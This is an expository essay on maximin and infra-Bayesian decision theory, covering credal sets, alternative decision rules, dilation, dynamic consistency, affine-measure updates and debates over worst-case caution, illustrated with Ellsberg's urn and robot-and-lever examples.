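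In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived maximin from axioms about choice, as Savage had done for expected utility. In their framework, an act gives a prize, or a lottery over prizes, in each state of the world. They kept most of the standard axioms: preferences are complete and transitive, they have no sudden jumps, at least one act is strictly better than another, and an act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall.

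They weakened the *independence* axiom. In its usual form, if you prefer $f$ to $g$, you must also prefer a coin toss between $f$ and $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$, for every act $h$. The urn example shows why a maximin agent violates this. Let $f$ be the bet on red, $g$ the bet on black, and $h$ the bet on yellow. The agent prefers $f$ to $g$. But the toss between $f$ and $h$ has a lower expectation of 1/6, while the toss between $g$ and $h$ has a lower expectation of 1/3, because the bet on yellow offsets the uncertainty in the bet on black but doesn't improve the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when $h$ gives the same result in every state, since a constant can't offset uncertainty.

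They added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*. If you are indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either one. In the toss between black and yellow, the mixture is strictly better.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probabilities such that the agent prefers the act with the higher value of

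$$\min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)].$$

The preferences determine $C$ uniquely. The theorem is a strong reason to take maximin seriously, because its axioms don't refer to sets of distributions or worst cases. But the argument depends on the axiom of uncertainty aversion, which a critic can reasonably say describes a taste for caution that a rational agent may lack. $C$ also needn't be the set of distributions consistent with the agent's evidence, as one of the alternatives to maximin shows.

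### Other rules for the same set

Troffaes compares several rules on a single example. The chance of heads $h$ lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and there are six options. His rewards for heads and tails determine the remaining columns:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
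| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

Maximin selects option 5, which pays the same either way.

*E-admissibility*, the rule Levi defended, permits any option that has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set. Option 2 is best if $h$ is below 0.4, option 3 is best between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 is best above 2/3, so the rule permits these three and excludes the option that maximin selects. Convexity also matters for this rule, because if the set contained only the two extreme chances, 0.28 and 0.7, option 3 would never be best and the rule would exclude it.

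*Maximality* removes an option only if a single other option has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. Option 5 beats option 4 and option 1 beats option 6 for every allowed $h$, so options 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain. Option 5 remains because no single option beats it for every allowed $h$. Option 2 is better than option 5 only when $h$ is below about 0.41, and option 3 is better only when $h$ is above 0.35.

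If the agent can randomize, it has a better choice than option 5. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 yields an average of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. No mixture can guarantee more, because if $h$ is 0.4, even the best option averages only 2.4. The maximin choice is therefore also optimal for a Bayesian who is certain that $h = 0.4$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that when there are finitely many options and the agent can mix them freely, there is always a probability distribution under which the maximin choice is optimal for a Bayesian. But the distribution depends on which options are available, so a maximin agent need not behave like the same Bayesian from one decision to the next.

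*Hurwicz's rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by $\alpha$ times its lower expectation plus $1 - \alpha$ times its upper expectation, where $\alpha$ measures the agent's pessimism. In this table the rule selects option 2 if $\alpha$ is below 1/7, option 3 if it is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 5 if it is above 5/6. When there are only two outcomes and $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, an agent using the rule makes the same choices as a maximin agent with a narrower set. With $\alpha = 0.75$, for example, an agent that allows chances from 0.28 to 0.7 chooses like a maximin agent that allows only 0.385 to 0.595. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether it is ignorant and moderately cautious or better informed and very cautious. This is why the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem may not match the agent's evidence.

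*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best option for the true chance, and selects the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Here it selects option 5, as maximin does, because option 5 is never more than 0.53 behind the best option. But its choice can depend on options that the agent doesn't take. If option 2 is removed, the largest regret of option 3 falls from 0.60 to 0.10, while that of option 5 falls only to 0.45, so the agent switches from option 5 to option 3. Maximin avoids this problem because each option's lower expectation doesn't depend on the other options.

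Troffaes finds it hard to single out the right rule. He notes that under E-admissibility and maximality, narrowing the credal set never adds an option to the permitted list, which he considers attractive. Maximin lacks this property. If the agent learns that $h$ is at least 0.36, it switches from option 5 to option 3, which it had previously rejected. But E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options without saying which to choose. They also allow option 1, which might average only 1.12. Infra-Bayesianism uses maximin because it gives one recommendation and a lower bound on the expected reward, which makes it possible to prove theorems about how well the agent does. Whether maximin is too cautious is a separate dispute.

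### Knowing only part of the world

Credal sets can also describe a world that is too complex for the agent to model. Suppose the robot receives an endless sequence of bits, and every even-numbered bit is 0. A supercomputer that simulates the weather produces the odd-numbered bits. As a credal set, the belief "every even bit is 0" is

$$C = \{p : p(\text{bit } 2k = 0) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

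The set contains every distribution that satisfies the condition, including some that the robot could never compute. The true distribution is in the set. A ticket that pays 1 if the fourth bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 1, and a similar ticket on the third bit has a lower expectation of 0. The robot can use the regularity it understands without assuming anything about the rest.

A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and bad guesses about such details made "Lever" fail in the room with the panel of lights. A credal set can instead contain every distribution that agrees with Lever about the tokens, with no restriction on the lights. That belief is true and makes no predictions about the lights.

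For an agent that acts, the distribution over histories depends on its policy. A *law* is therefore a function $\Lambda$ that assigns to each policy $\pi$ a set of distributions over histories. The simplest way to obtain one is to start with a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments and collect the distributions that they produce together with the policy:

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \{\mu^\pi : \mu \in \mathcal{E}\}.$$

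Here $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\mu$. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the lower expectation of its total reward over $\Lambda(\pi)$.

Suppose the robot has two pulls and knows only one thing about the levers. If the left lever fails to drop a token, the right lever will certainly drop one on the next pull. Anything else may happen. Take the policy "pull left; if a token drops, pull left again, otherwise pull right." Three histories are possible:

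- Left pays twice, for 2 tokens.
- Left pays and then fails, for 1 token.
- Left fails and then right pays, for 1 token.

The set $\Lambda(\pi)$ contains every distribution over these three histories, and the lower expectation is 1. For the policy "pull left twice," the set also allows the history in which both pulls fail, so the lower expectation is 0. Of the eight deterministic policies, only two guarantee a token. Both pull left first and switch to the right lever after a failure, differing only in what they do after a success. The robot has found a good policy without assigning a probability to the outcome of the first pull, and the guarantee holds in any world that obeys the law, no matter how much computation that world contains.

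An agent that uses laws still needs a form of realizability, but a weaker one. The true environment has to satisfy some law on the agent's list, without having to match a hypothesis exactly. A useful law rules out enough possibilities to support a guarantee, without ruling out the true environment. The law "anything may happen" is always true, but under it every policy that pulls the levers twice has a lower expectation of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one of these policies to another.

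Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI already contains hypotheses that resemble partial ones. Some programs in its prior eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations may then add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability could represent ignorance, rather than the chance that the agent dies, which is the usual interpretation. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the hypothesis gave it, so the missing probability can be distributed among the outcomes in any way.

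If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the maximin value of this set equals AIXI's usual value. This is because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which is as bad as death. But in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. A safe action gives 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If stopping means death, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3 and makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't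 by itself justify being pessimistic about it.

An agent that is unsure which law is true can combine several laws in two ways, both of which Aryal and colleagues implement. It can merge all the sets into one and take the worst case overall, or it can give each law a prior probability and average their lower expectations. Suppose the robot considers the law about the two levers and also the law "anything may happen." If it merges them, every policy has a lower expectation of 0, so the useful law doesn't affect its choice. If it gives each law a probability of 1/2, the two good policies are worth 0.5 and all the others are worth 0, so the robot chooses one of the good policies. For this reason, infra-Bayesian agents usually have a prior over laws, and they then need a way to revise it as observations come in.

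## How should a set of models change with new evidence?

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members. When the agent observes $E$, the set $C$ becomes

$$C_E = \{p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in C,\ p(E) > 0\},$$

which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard assumption. It often works well. Suppose the robot with two levers isn't sure how probable "generous" was at the start, and allows every prior from 0.1 to 0.9. Each token from the left lever multiplies the odds for "generous" by 4. One token turns the range into 0.31 to 0.97, and after ten tokens in a row every member of the set gives "generous" a probability above 0.9999.

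If the robot had allowed every prior from 0 to 1, its range of probabilities would still be 0 to 1 after any number of tokens, because every later probability has some prior that leads to it. Philosophers call this failure to learn *belief inertia*. It did not trouble Walley, who thought that complete ignorance is a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful, and that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

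Inertia can also occur when the robot is only partly ignorant. Suppose the robot watching a coin believes only that the chance of heads is some fixed number between 0.25 and 0.75. Under one distribution in its set, the chance is 0.25. It is still 0.25 after a thousand heads in a row, so a ticket on the next toss still has a lower expectation of 25 cents. This happens because the rule conditions each distribution separately, without comparing how well they predicted the tosses.

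### Dilation

Evidence can also widen the set. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone picks a statement X that you know nothing about. He writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the marks that show which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" up.

"X" is on the heads side exactly when X is true, so now that "X" has come up, your probability for heads equals your probability for X, which we can call $x$. If "not X" had come up, it would be $1 - x$. Since you know nothing about X, your credal set contains every $x$ from 0 to 1. Whichever side you see, your probability for heads goes from exactly 1/2 before the toss to the whole range from 0 to 1 after it. This widening is called *dilation*.

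White objected that you know in advance where you will end up, so you should already be there. The usual reply is that each member of the set changes sensibly. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.9 raises their probability for heads to 0.9 after seeing "X" and lowers it to 0.1 after seeing "not X", and these average to 1/2. People with different opinions about X would disagree about heads after the toss, and none of them would be unreasonable.

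That seems right as a defense of the opinion, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on lower expectations. Suppose a maximin agent pays 40 cents before the toss for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. The price is good because the lower expectation is 50 cents. After the toss the lower expectation is 0, whichever side is up, so the agent will sell the ticket for a cent and lose 39 cents for certain. It would have done better not to look. A Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, according to a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

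### The urn again

The agent in that example planned to buy the ticket and keep it, then abandoned the plan. The reason is easier to see with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize of 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is right. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) and *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) both discuss versions of this problem.

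In advance, planning to bet on black amounts to the earlier bet on "black or yellow," which has a lower expectation of 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow," which has a lower expectation of 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Now it hears "not yellow" and conditions every distribution. If $b$ is again the original probability of black, between 0 and 2/3, the probability of red becomes

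$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + b},$$

which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red.

The worst case for black is now an urn in which all sixty unknown balls are yellow. That urn did no harm to the original plan because it gave the agent a 2/3 chance of winning before having to bet, but conditioning discards this fact.

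An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the policy it judged best in advance is still best after each observation. Bayesians have this property because expected reward under a single distribution is a sum of two parts, one from the outcomes in the observed event $E$ and one from all other outcomes. The second part is the same for all policies that differ only after $E$, so dropping it doesn't change their order. With a set of distributions, the second part affects which distribution is worst, so dropping it can change their order.

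Inconsistency makes the agent worse off here. If the agent foresees that it will switch to red, the lower expectation of the whole game is 1/3 instead of 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that in their version, such an agent would rather choose without the information.

Hanany and Klibanoff give a short argument that no rule based only on what can still happen will always preserve the agent's plan. If the game is changed so that yellow loses, the agent prefers red to black in advance, as in the original urn. But once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same as in the first game. An agent whose rule depends only on this choice must make the same bet in both games, so it departs from its plan in one of them.

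### Affine measures

An updated belief therefore has to carry some information about outcomes that did not happen. Appel and Kosoy store it in an *affine measure*, or a-measure. This is a pair $(m, k)$, where $m = \lambda p$ is a probability distribution $p$ multiplied by a scale $\lambda \ge 0$, and $k \ge 0$ is a constant. It gives a reward function $f$, with values between 0 and 1, the value

$$m(f) + k = \lambda E_p[f] + k.$$

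The scale records the probability that $p$ assigned to the observations so far, and the constant records the expected reward from outcomes that those observations have ruled out. An ordinary distribution is the pair $(p, 0)$.

An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set $H$ of affine measures. Its lower expectation is the worst value that any member gives,

$$\underline{E}_H[f] = \min_{(m,k) \in H} \big(m(f) + k\big),$$

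and it must be normalized, so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. A credal set becomes an infradistribution when each $p$ is replaced by $(p, 0)$.

The full definition adds two technical conditions. Lower expectations must vary continuously with the rewards, and $H$ must contain everything that could be added without changing any lower expectation. The second condition ensures that two different infradistributions always give different lower expectations for some reward function. Some of the additions assign negative probabilities to some outcomes, with a constant large enough to compensate. Calculations can leave these out because they are never needed to find the worst case.

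We can also describe an infradistribution without sets, by giving its lower expectation for every reward function. For a single distribution, this expectation is linear, meaning that the value of a mixture of reward functions is the weighted average of their values, but for an infradistribution it only has to be concave. A mixture can therefore be worth more than that average, as the coin toss between black and yellow was in the original urn.

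### The infra-Bayesian update

Suppose the agent observes $E$, and let $g$ be the reward that its plan would have earned in each outcome outside $E$. The update first changes every affine measure as follows:

$$(m, k) \;\mapsto\; \big(m_E,\ k + m(g \text{ outside } E)\big).$$

Here $m_E$ is $m$ with everything outside $E$ set to zero, and $m(g \text{ outside } E)$ is the expected reward from the excluded outcomes. In the second step, the agent renormalizes. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the lower expectations of the constant rewards 0 and 1 after the first step. The agent subtracts $v_0$ from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by $v_1 - v_0$.

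In the urn, $g = 1$ on yellow when yellow wins. After "not yellow", each affine measure has weight 1/3 on red, weight $b$ on black, and a constant of $2/3 - b$, which was the probability of yellow. The two bets are worth

$$\text{black: } b + \left(\tfrac23 - b\right) = \tfrac23, \qquad \text{red: } \tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac23 - b\right) = 1 - b \ge \tfrac13.$$

The lower expectations are 2/3 and 1/3, as they were in advance, and the agent bets on black as planned. Renormalizing changes nothing, because $v_0 = 0$ and $v_1 = 1$.

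When yellow loses, $g = 0$ and the constant stays at 0. Now $v_1 = 1/3$, so the second step multiplies everything by 3. The numbers change, but red is still ahead:

| Game and bet | In advance | Every distribution conditioned | Infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow wins, bet on black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow wins, bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow loses, bet on black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
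| Yellow loses, bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The general reason is that the updated lower expectation of any reward function $f$ is

$$\underline{E}_{H \mid E}[f] = \frac{\underline{E}_H[f \text{ on } E,\ g \text{ outside } E] - v_0}{v_1 - v_0}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the value, before the update, of a policy that earns $f$ if $E$ happens and $g$ otherwise. The rest of the formula only shifts and rescales this value, so the update preserves the ranking of policies that agree outside $E$.

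For a single distribution $p$, the first step gives the measure $p_E$ and a constant $v_0$ equal to the expected reward outside $E$. The constant reward 1 then has value $p(E) + v_0$, so $v_1 - v_0 = p(E)$. Renormalizing removes the constant and divides $p_E$ by $p(E)$. The result is Bayes' rule, which does not depend on $g$. In simulations by Aryal and colleagues, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single affine measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

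With this update, the agent also keeps its ticket in White's example. Suppose "X" comes up, and the agent would have kept the ticket if "not X" had come up. Before renormalizing, keeping it is worth $x/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1/2$ for every $x$, while selling it for a cent has an expectation as low as half a cent. The agent still dilates, in the sense that it would pay nothing for a new ticket offered only when "X" comes up. But it would also have turned down that offer in advance, so refusing it doesn't depart from the agent's plan.

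The update fails when $v_1 = v_0$, because the second step would divide by zero. This happens if the agent planned to bet on red and then hears that the ball is yellow. The worst urn for that plan contains no yellow balls, so rewards on yellow make no difference to the worst case. A Bayesian has the same problem with an observation of probability zero.

A prior over several laws usually solves this. If law $i$ has prior weight $w_i$, its new weight is proportional to

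$$w_i \,(v_1^i - v_0^i),$$

where $v_0^i$ and $v_1^i$ are the two lower expectations computed from that law alone. A law for which nothing is at stake gets a weight of zero, and the remaining laws decide. For laws that consist of a single distribution, $v_1^i - v_0^i$ is the probability of the observation, and this is again Bayes' rule. The weights also provide a way around belief inertia, since the agent can divide a wide range of chances into several narrower laws and learn which of them predict well.

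### Belief and value no longer separate

A Bayesian's probabilities after an observation depend on the prior and the evidence, but not on what the Bayesian wants, so a weather forecaster can publish one probability of rain for both farmers and holidaymakers. Infra-Bayesian agents can't share their beliefs in this way, because their update depends on $g$.

Even the weights on the laws depend on whether yellow wins. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the usual urn and 1/2 to an urn with thirty balls of each color, and then hears "not yellow." For the second urn, $v_1 - v_0$ is 2/3 whether yellow wins or loses. For the usual urn, it is 1 if yellow wins and 1/3 if yellow loses. The same evidence therefore raises the weight of the usual urn to 3/5 if yellow wins and lowers it to 1/3 if yellow loses. Such a weight is better understood as a measure of how much is at stake under a law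 than as the probability that the law is true.

The agent's plans matter as well as its rewards. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails." There are two possible environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that is up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands heads, the agent earns 0 for saying "heads" and 1 for saying "tails." If it lands tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says.

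The coin lands heads. If the agent conditions on this and considers only what is left, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to prefer either. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned on tails:

- If it would have said "tails," that part is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now has a lower expectation of 0.25 and saying "tails" has one of 0.5, so "tails" is better.
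- If it would have said "heads," that part is worth 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now has a lower expectation of 0.25 and saying "tails" has one of 0, so "heads" is better.

The right word on heads thus depends on what the agent would have said on tails, even though the coin did not land tails.

This is demanding for an agent with limited computing power. An agent that could think through every branch beforehand would not need to update, because it could follow its original policy. Updating is useful to an agent that plans as it goes, but if that agent has not worked out what it would have done in the branches that did not happen, it has to guess $g$.

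The idea of fixing the excluded rewards is older than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, studied update rules for agents without a single prior. As Pires explains, one family of these rules ranks two options after $E$ by which one the agent preferred in advance, when both give the same fixed reward outside $E$. The infra-Bayesian update ranks options the same way and takes the fixed reward from the agent's own plan.

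Gilboa and Schmeidler favored fixing the payoff if $E$ does not happen at the best possible prize, so that the agent is always disappointed that $E$ happened. This corresponds to *maximum likelihood* updating, which keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable and conditions them on it. In the urn, that leaves only the distribution without yellow, under which a bet on black is worth 2/3 and a bet on red 1/3. These values are right when yellow wins, because yellow then pays the best prize, but when yellow loses, the same rule makes the agent abandon its plan to bet on red.

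Hill (2020) doubts that dynamic consistency really conflicts with preferences that violate expected utility. Using the example of an investor who faces the same bets for millions of dollars, Hill argues that the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formulation is compatible with such preferences.

### Keeping ordinary sets of distributions

Epstein and Schneider keep the obvious rule of conditioning every distribution in the set, but restrict which sets are allowed. A set is *rectangular* for an observation of whether $E$ happened if it contains every distribution that combines the probability of $E$ from one member, the probabilities given $E$ from a second, and the probabilities given that $E$ didn't happen from a third. The worst case given $E$ can then be chosen separately from the other two parts, so it is the same before and after the observation.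 They proved that if an agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage, along with some standard conditions, it is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions every distribution.

The urn's set is not rectangular for "yellow or not," because $b$ determines both the chance of yellow and the chance of black among the other balls. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets these two vary independently. One member takes the chance of yellow from an urn with no yellow balls and the chance of black among the other balls from an urn with no black ones, so it gives red a probability of 1, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. "Black or yellow" now has a lower expectation of 0 and "red or yellow" still has 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red from the start and is consistent only because it has given up the better plan.

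Epstein and Schneider accept this result for their version of the urn and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They add that the set an agent uses for choosing need not be the set of distributions it considers possible. This distinction makes the extra member less absurd, but it doesn't recover the lost third of a prize.

Their approach fits better when each step brings new uncertainty. In one example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of going up can be anything in a fixed interval, regardless of what happened before. The resulting set is rectangular without any additions. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. The urn's original set is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red.

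Hanany and Klibanoff allow any credal set whose members all give the observation a positive probability, but they condition only some of the distributions. They require the chosen plan to remain at least as good as every available plan that agrees with it outside $E$. When yellow wins, the agent can meet this requirement by keeping only the distributions that make black at least as probable as red ($b \ge 1/3$). Black then has a lower expectation of 1/2 after "not yellow," compared with 1/3 for red. When yellow loses, the agent instead keeps the distributions with $b \le 1/3$.

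These rules also depend on excluded outcomes, and on the menu of options. Suppose that when yellow wins, the agent could also choose a hedge that pays 0.6 whether the ball is red or black. It still plans to bet on black, since the hedge's lower expectation in advance is only 0.6. But to keep preferring black after "not yellow," it must now drop every distribution with $b$ below 1/2, so an option it never takes has changed its beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every rule of this kind depends on the menu. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't depend on the menu once $g$ is fixed, and it gives black a value of 2/3 with or without the hedge.

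Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that no rule that produces a set of distributions over the remaining outcomes can always preserve the full ranking of the available plans, rather than just the top choice. A variant of the urn shows why. Yellow pays 1/2, and red pays at least as much as black under every plan considered. Before any evidence, if black pays less than 1/2, the worst urn has no yellow balls, and an extra cent on black is worth twice as much as an extra cent on red. If black pays more than 1/2, the worst urn has no black balls, and an extra cent on black is worth nothing. After "not yellow," the worst case for all these plans is the same member of the set of distributions over red and black, the one that makes red least probable, so the relative worth of a cent on each color can't change at 1/2. The infra-Bayesian update allows this change because its constants still include what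 each urn would have paid on yellow.

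## Is preparing for the worst case too cautious?

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent to its plan, but the agent chose that plan using the maximin rule, which compares policies only by their worst cases. Suppose the robot's right lever pays with probability 0.4, and the robot knows only that the left lever pays with probability between 0.39 and 0.99. Under the maximin rule, the robot pulls the right lever. To avoid losing an average of 0.01 tokens per pull, it gives up the chance of gaining as much as 0.59. It won't even test the left lever, because in the worst case each test brings the same average loss and reveals nothing useful.

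Kosoy's main reply to this objection is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many laws and assumes the worst only within each one, so it is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. The robot could split its belief about the left lever into six laws, one for chances from 0.39 to 0.49, the next for 0.49 to 0.59, and so on. If it considers the six equally likely, the left lever is worth the average of their lower limits, which is 0.64, so the robot pulls left. If the lever then keeps failing, the laws with high limits lose weight and the robot can go back to the right lever.

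Suppose a meteor might strike tomorrow. A day's work is worth 10 if no meteor comes and 0 if one does, while a day of saying goodbye to friends is worth 1 either way. An agent that treats the meteor as possible, without giving it a probability, and plans for the worst case will say goodbye every day. An agent that gives 95% of its prior to "no meteor" and 5% to "there may be a meteor" values work at 9.5 and goodbyes at 1, so it goes to work. It will still phone its friends if the call reduces the day's value by only 0.01. If the meteor makes everything worthless whatever the agent does, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the agent can ignore it.

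The reply works, but most of the improvement comes from the prior. For a single pull of the left lever, averaging the six laws gives the same result as one credal set with chances from 0.64 to 0.74. The robot is still a maximin agent, but it is bolder because its set is narrower.

### Two bets on one coin

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Elga used the two coin bets from the hedging discussion to argue that rational agents have a single probability for everything. Each bet wins 15 on one side of the coin and loses 10 on the other, and the two bets win on opposite sides, so an agent that refuses both gives up a certain gain of 5.

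A maximin agent that compares whole policies takes both bets, and it doesn't need to commit to this in advance. Once it holds the first bet, its worst case is a loss of 10, and adding the second bet guarantees a gain of 5. It can foresee that it will accept the second bet, so it accepts the first.

This reasoning requires the agent to know that the second bet is coming. If the second bet comes with a known probability $q$ that doesn't depend on the coin, the agent can accept the first bet with probability $q$ and the second whenever it comes. Its average gain is $5q$ however the coin lands, as long as it keeps to this plan after randomizing. But if it has no idea whether there will be a second bet, the worst case is that there won't be one, so it refuses the first bet. When the second arrives, it refuses that too. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 1/2 values each bet at 2.5, so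 it accepts both and gains 5 without needing to know that the second is coming. The maximin agent does worse here, and the only defense is that its refusals protect it in other situations.

They do protect it when the person offering the bets knows more than the agent, as Omega did in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein also attribute the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn to a suspicion that the bets are rigged. They meant this as a reason not to revise decision theory, but the suspicion will often be correct for an agent surrounded by others who can predict it. A Bayesian agent can share the suspicion only if it can describe the rigging well enough to include it in its prior.

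### Sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) also argues that anyone who accepts the usual choices with the urn as rational must accept behavior that most economists consider absurd. An agent that makes those choices may turn down free information or let sunk costs affect its decisions.

The two ways of updating a credal set illustrate both problems. An agent that conditions every distribution will abandon its plan after hearing "not yellow," so it would rather not hear it. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plan, but its choice between red and black then depends on whether yellow would have won, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy because yellow is now impossible.

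The diner would be better off by her own standards if she forgot the price, but the infra-Bayesian agent would be worse off by its own standards if it forgot about yellow, because the lower expectation of its policy would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade those who reject the standard itself, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein do. An agent has to count the outcomes that didn't happen if it wants a guarantee for its policy as a whole, but otherwise it has no reason to.

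### Where does the set come from?

A critic can also object that maximin only replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set. If the lower limit for the left lever were 0.41 instead of 0.39, the robot would pull left forever instead of right forever. A Bayesian has to specify a probability for every part of the range, while a maximin agent has to specify only the two ends. But the maximin agent's choice depends entirely on the lower end.

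Making a set too wide is safer than making it too narrow. A set that is wider than necessary still contains the truth, so the guarantee still holds, although it is weaker. Widening a prior doesn't provide the same safety, because spreading probability over more hypotheses leaves less for the others. But an agent that always errs toward wider sets will end up with the law "anything may happen," which gives it no guidance.

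The constants in affine measures allow caution to vary by degrees. Suppose the robot has one token and can stake any part of it, $x$, on heads at even odds. With a credal set of chances from 0.4 to 0.6, it stakes nothing. If every chance in the set were above 1/2, it would stake the whole token. Now keep the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but attach a constant of 0.1 to the distribution with chance 0.4, with smaller constants in between. The robot's value is then $1 + 0.2x$ at a chance of 0.6 and $1.1 - 0.2x$ at 0.4. The smaller of the two is highest when $x = 0.25$, so the robot stakes a quarter of its token. The constant means that the robot will accept an expected result 0.1 lower if the chance of heads is really 0.4 than if it is 0.6.

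Such handicaps are the key to Kosoy's claim that maximin includes other decision rules. She says that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the agent's hypotheses may depend on its rewards. To see why, let $V^*(\mu)$ be the most that any policy can earn in environment $\mu$, and let $c$ be the largest of these values. Give each environment the constant $c - V^*(\mu)$. The lower expectation of a policy is then

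$$\min_\mu \big(V(\pi,\mu) + c - V^*(\mu)\big) = c - \max_\mu \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu),$$

so the policy with the highest lower expectation is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

Kosoy also reports an unpublished theorem that covers almost any guarantee one might want. It concerns a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected reward for every environment. Under mild conditions, she says, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose maximin policies are exactly those that meet the strictest achievable requirement. Maximin over an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can't reproduce every decision rule, since some rules reward optimism. Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha = 0.25$ values a bet on either side of a completely unknown coin at 0.75, but an equal mixture of the two bets at only 0.5. An infradistribution can't assign these values, because it never values a mixture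 below the average of its parts.

If Kosoy is right, maximin can produce nearly any degree of caution, depending on the choice of set and constants. This weakens the complaint that the rule is too pessimistic, but makes it more important to explain where the set comes from. A credal set is true if it contains the true distribution and false otherwise. A handicap is harder to justify by evidence because it specifies how much the agent demands in each environment, and two agents with the same information could reasonably demand different amounts.

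Kosoy proposes a prior that favors simple laws. Solomonoff's universal prior is often defended by saying that the universe is simple, but an agent with limited computing power would also have to assume that the universe is easy to compute, which is false. A simplicity prior over laws assumes only that the universe has some properties that are simple and easy to compute, such as every even bit being 0. This is much more plausible, though the agent must still decide how much weight to give each law.

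### The price of caution in two experiments

Aryal and colleagues tried to measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution in a workshop paper from May 2026. Two of their experiments are relevant here. Both use *bandits*, problems like the robot's levers, where the agent repeatedly chooses which arm to pull.

The first is the earlier experiment in which one arm pays with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per pull on average. Its regret is largest, at 0.3 per pull, when the first arm pays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. A Bayesian can fall short by 0.5 per pull if its prior favors the first arm, though not if its prior is uniform.

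A maximin agent also aims for the highest guaranteed reward, which is not quite the same as low regret. An agent that pulled the first arm with probability 3/8 would never have an average regret above 0.19 per pull, provided the chances can't depend on its random choices. But its guaranteed reward would be only 0.3625.
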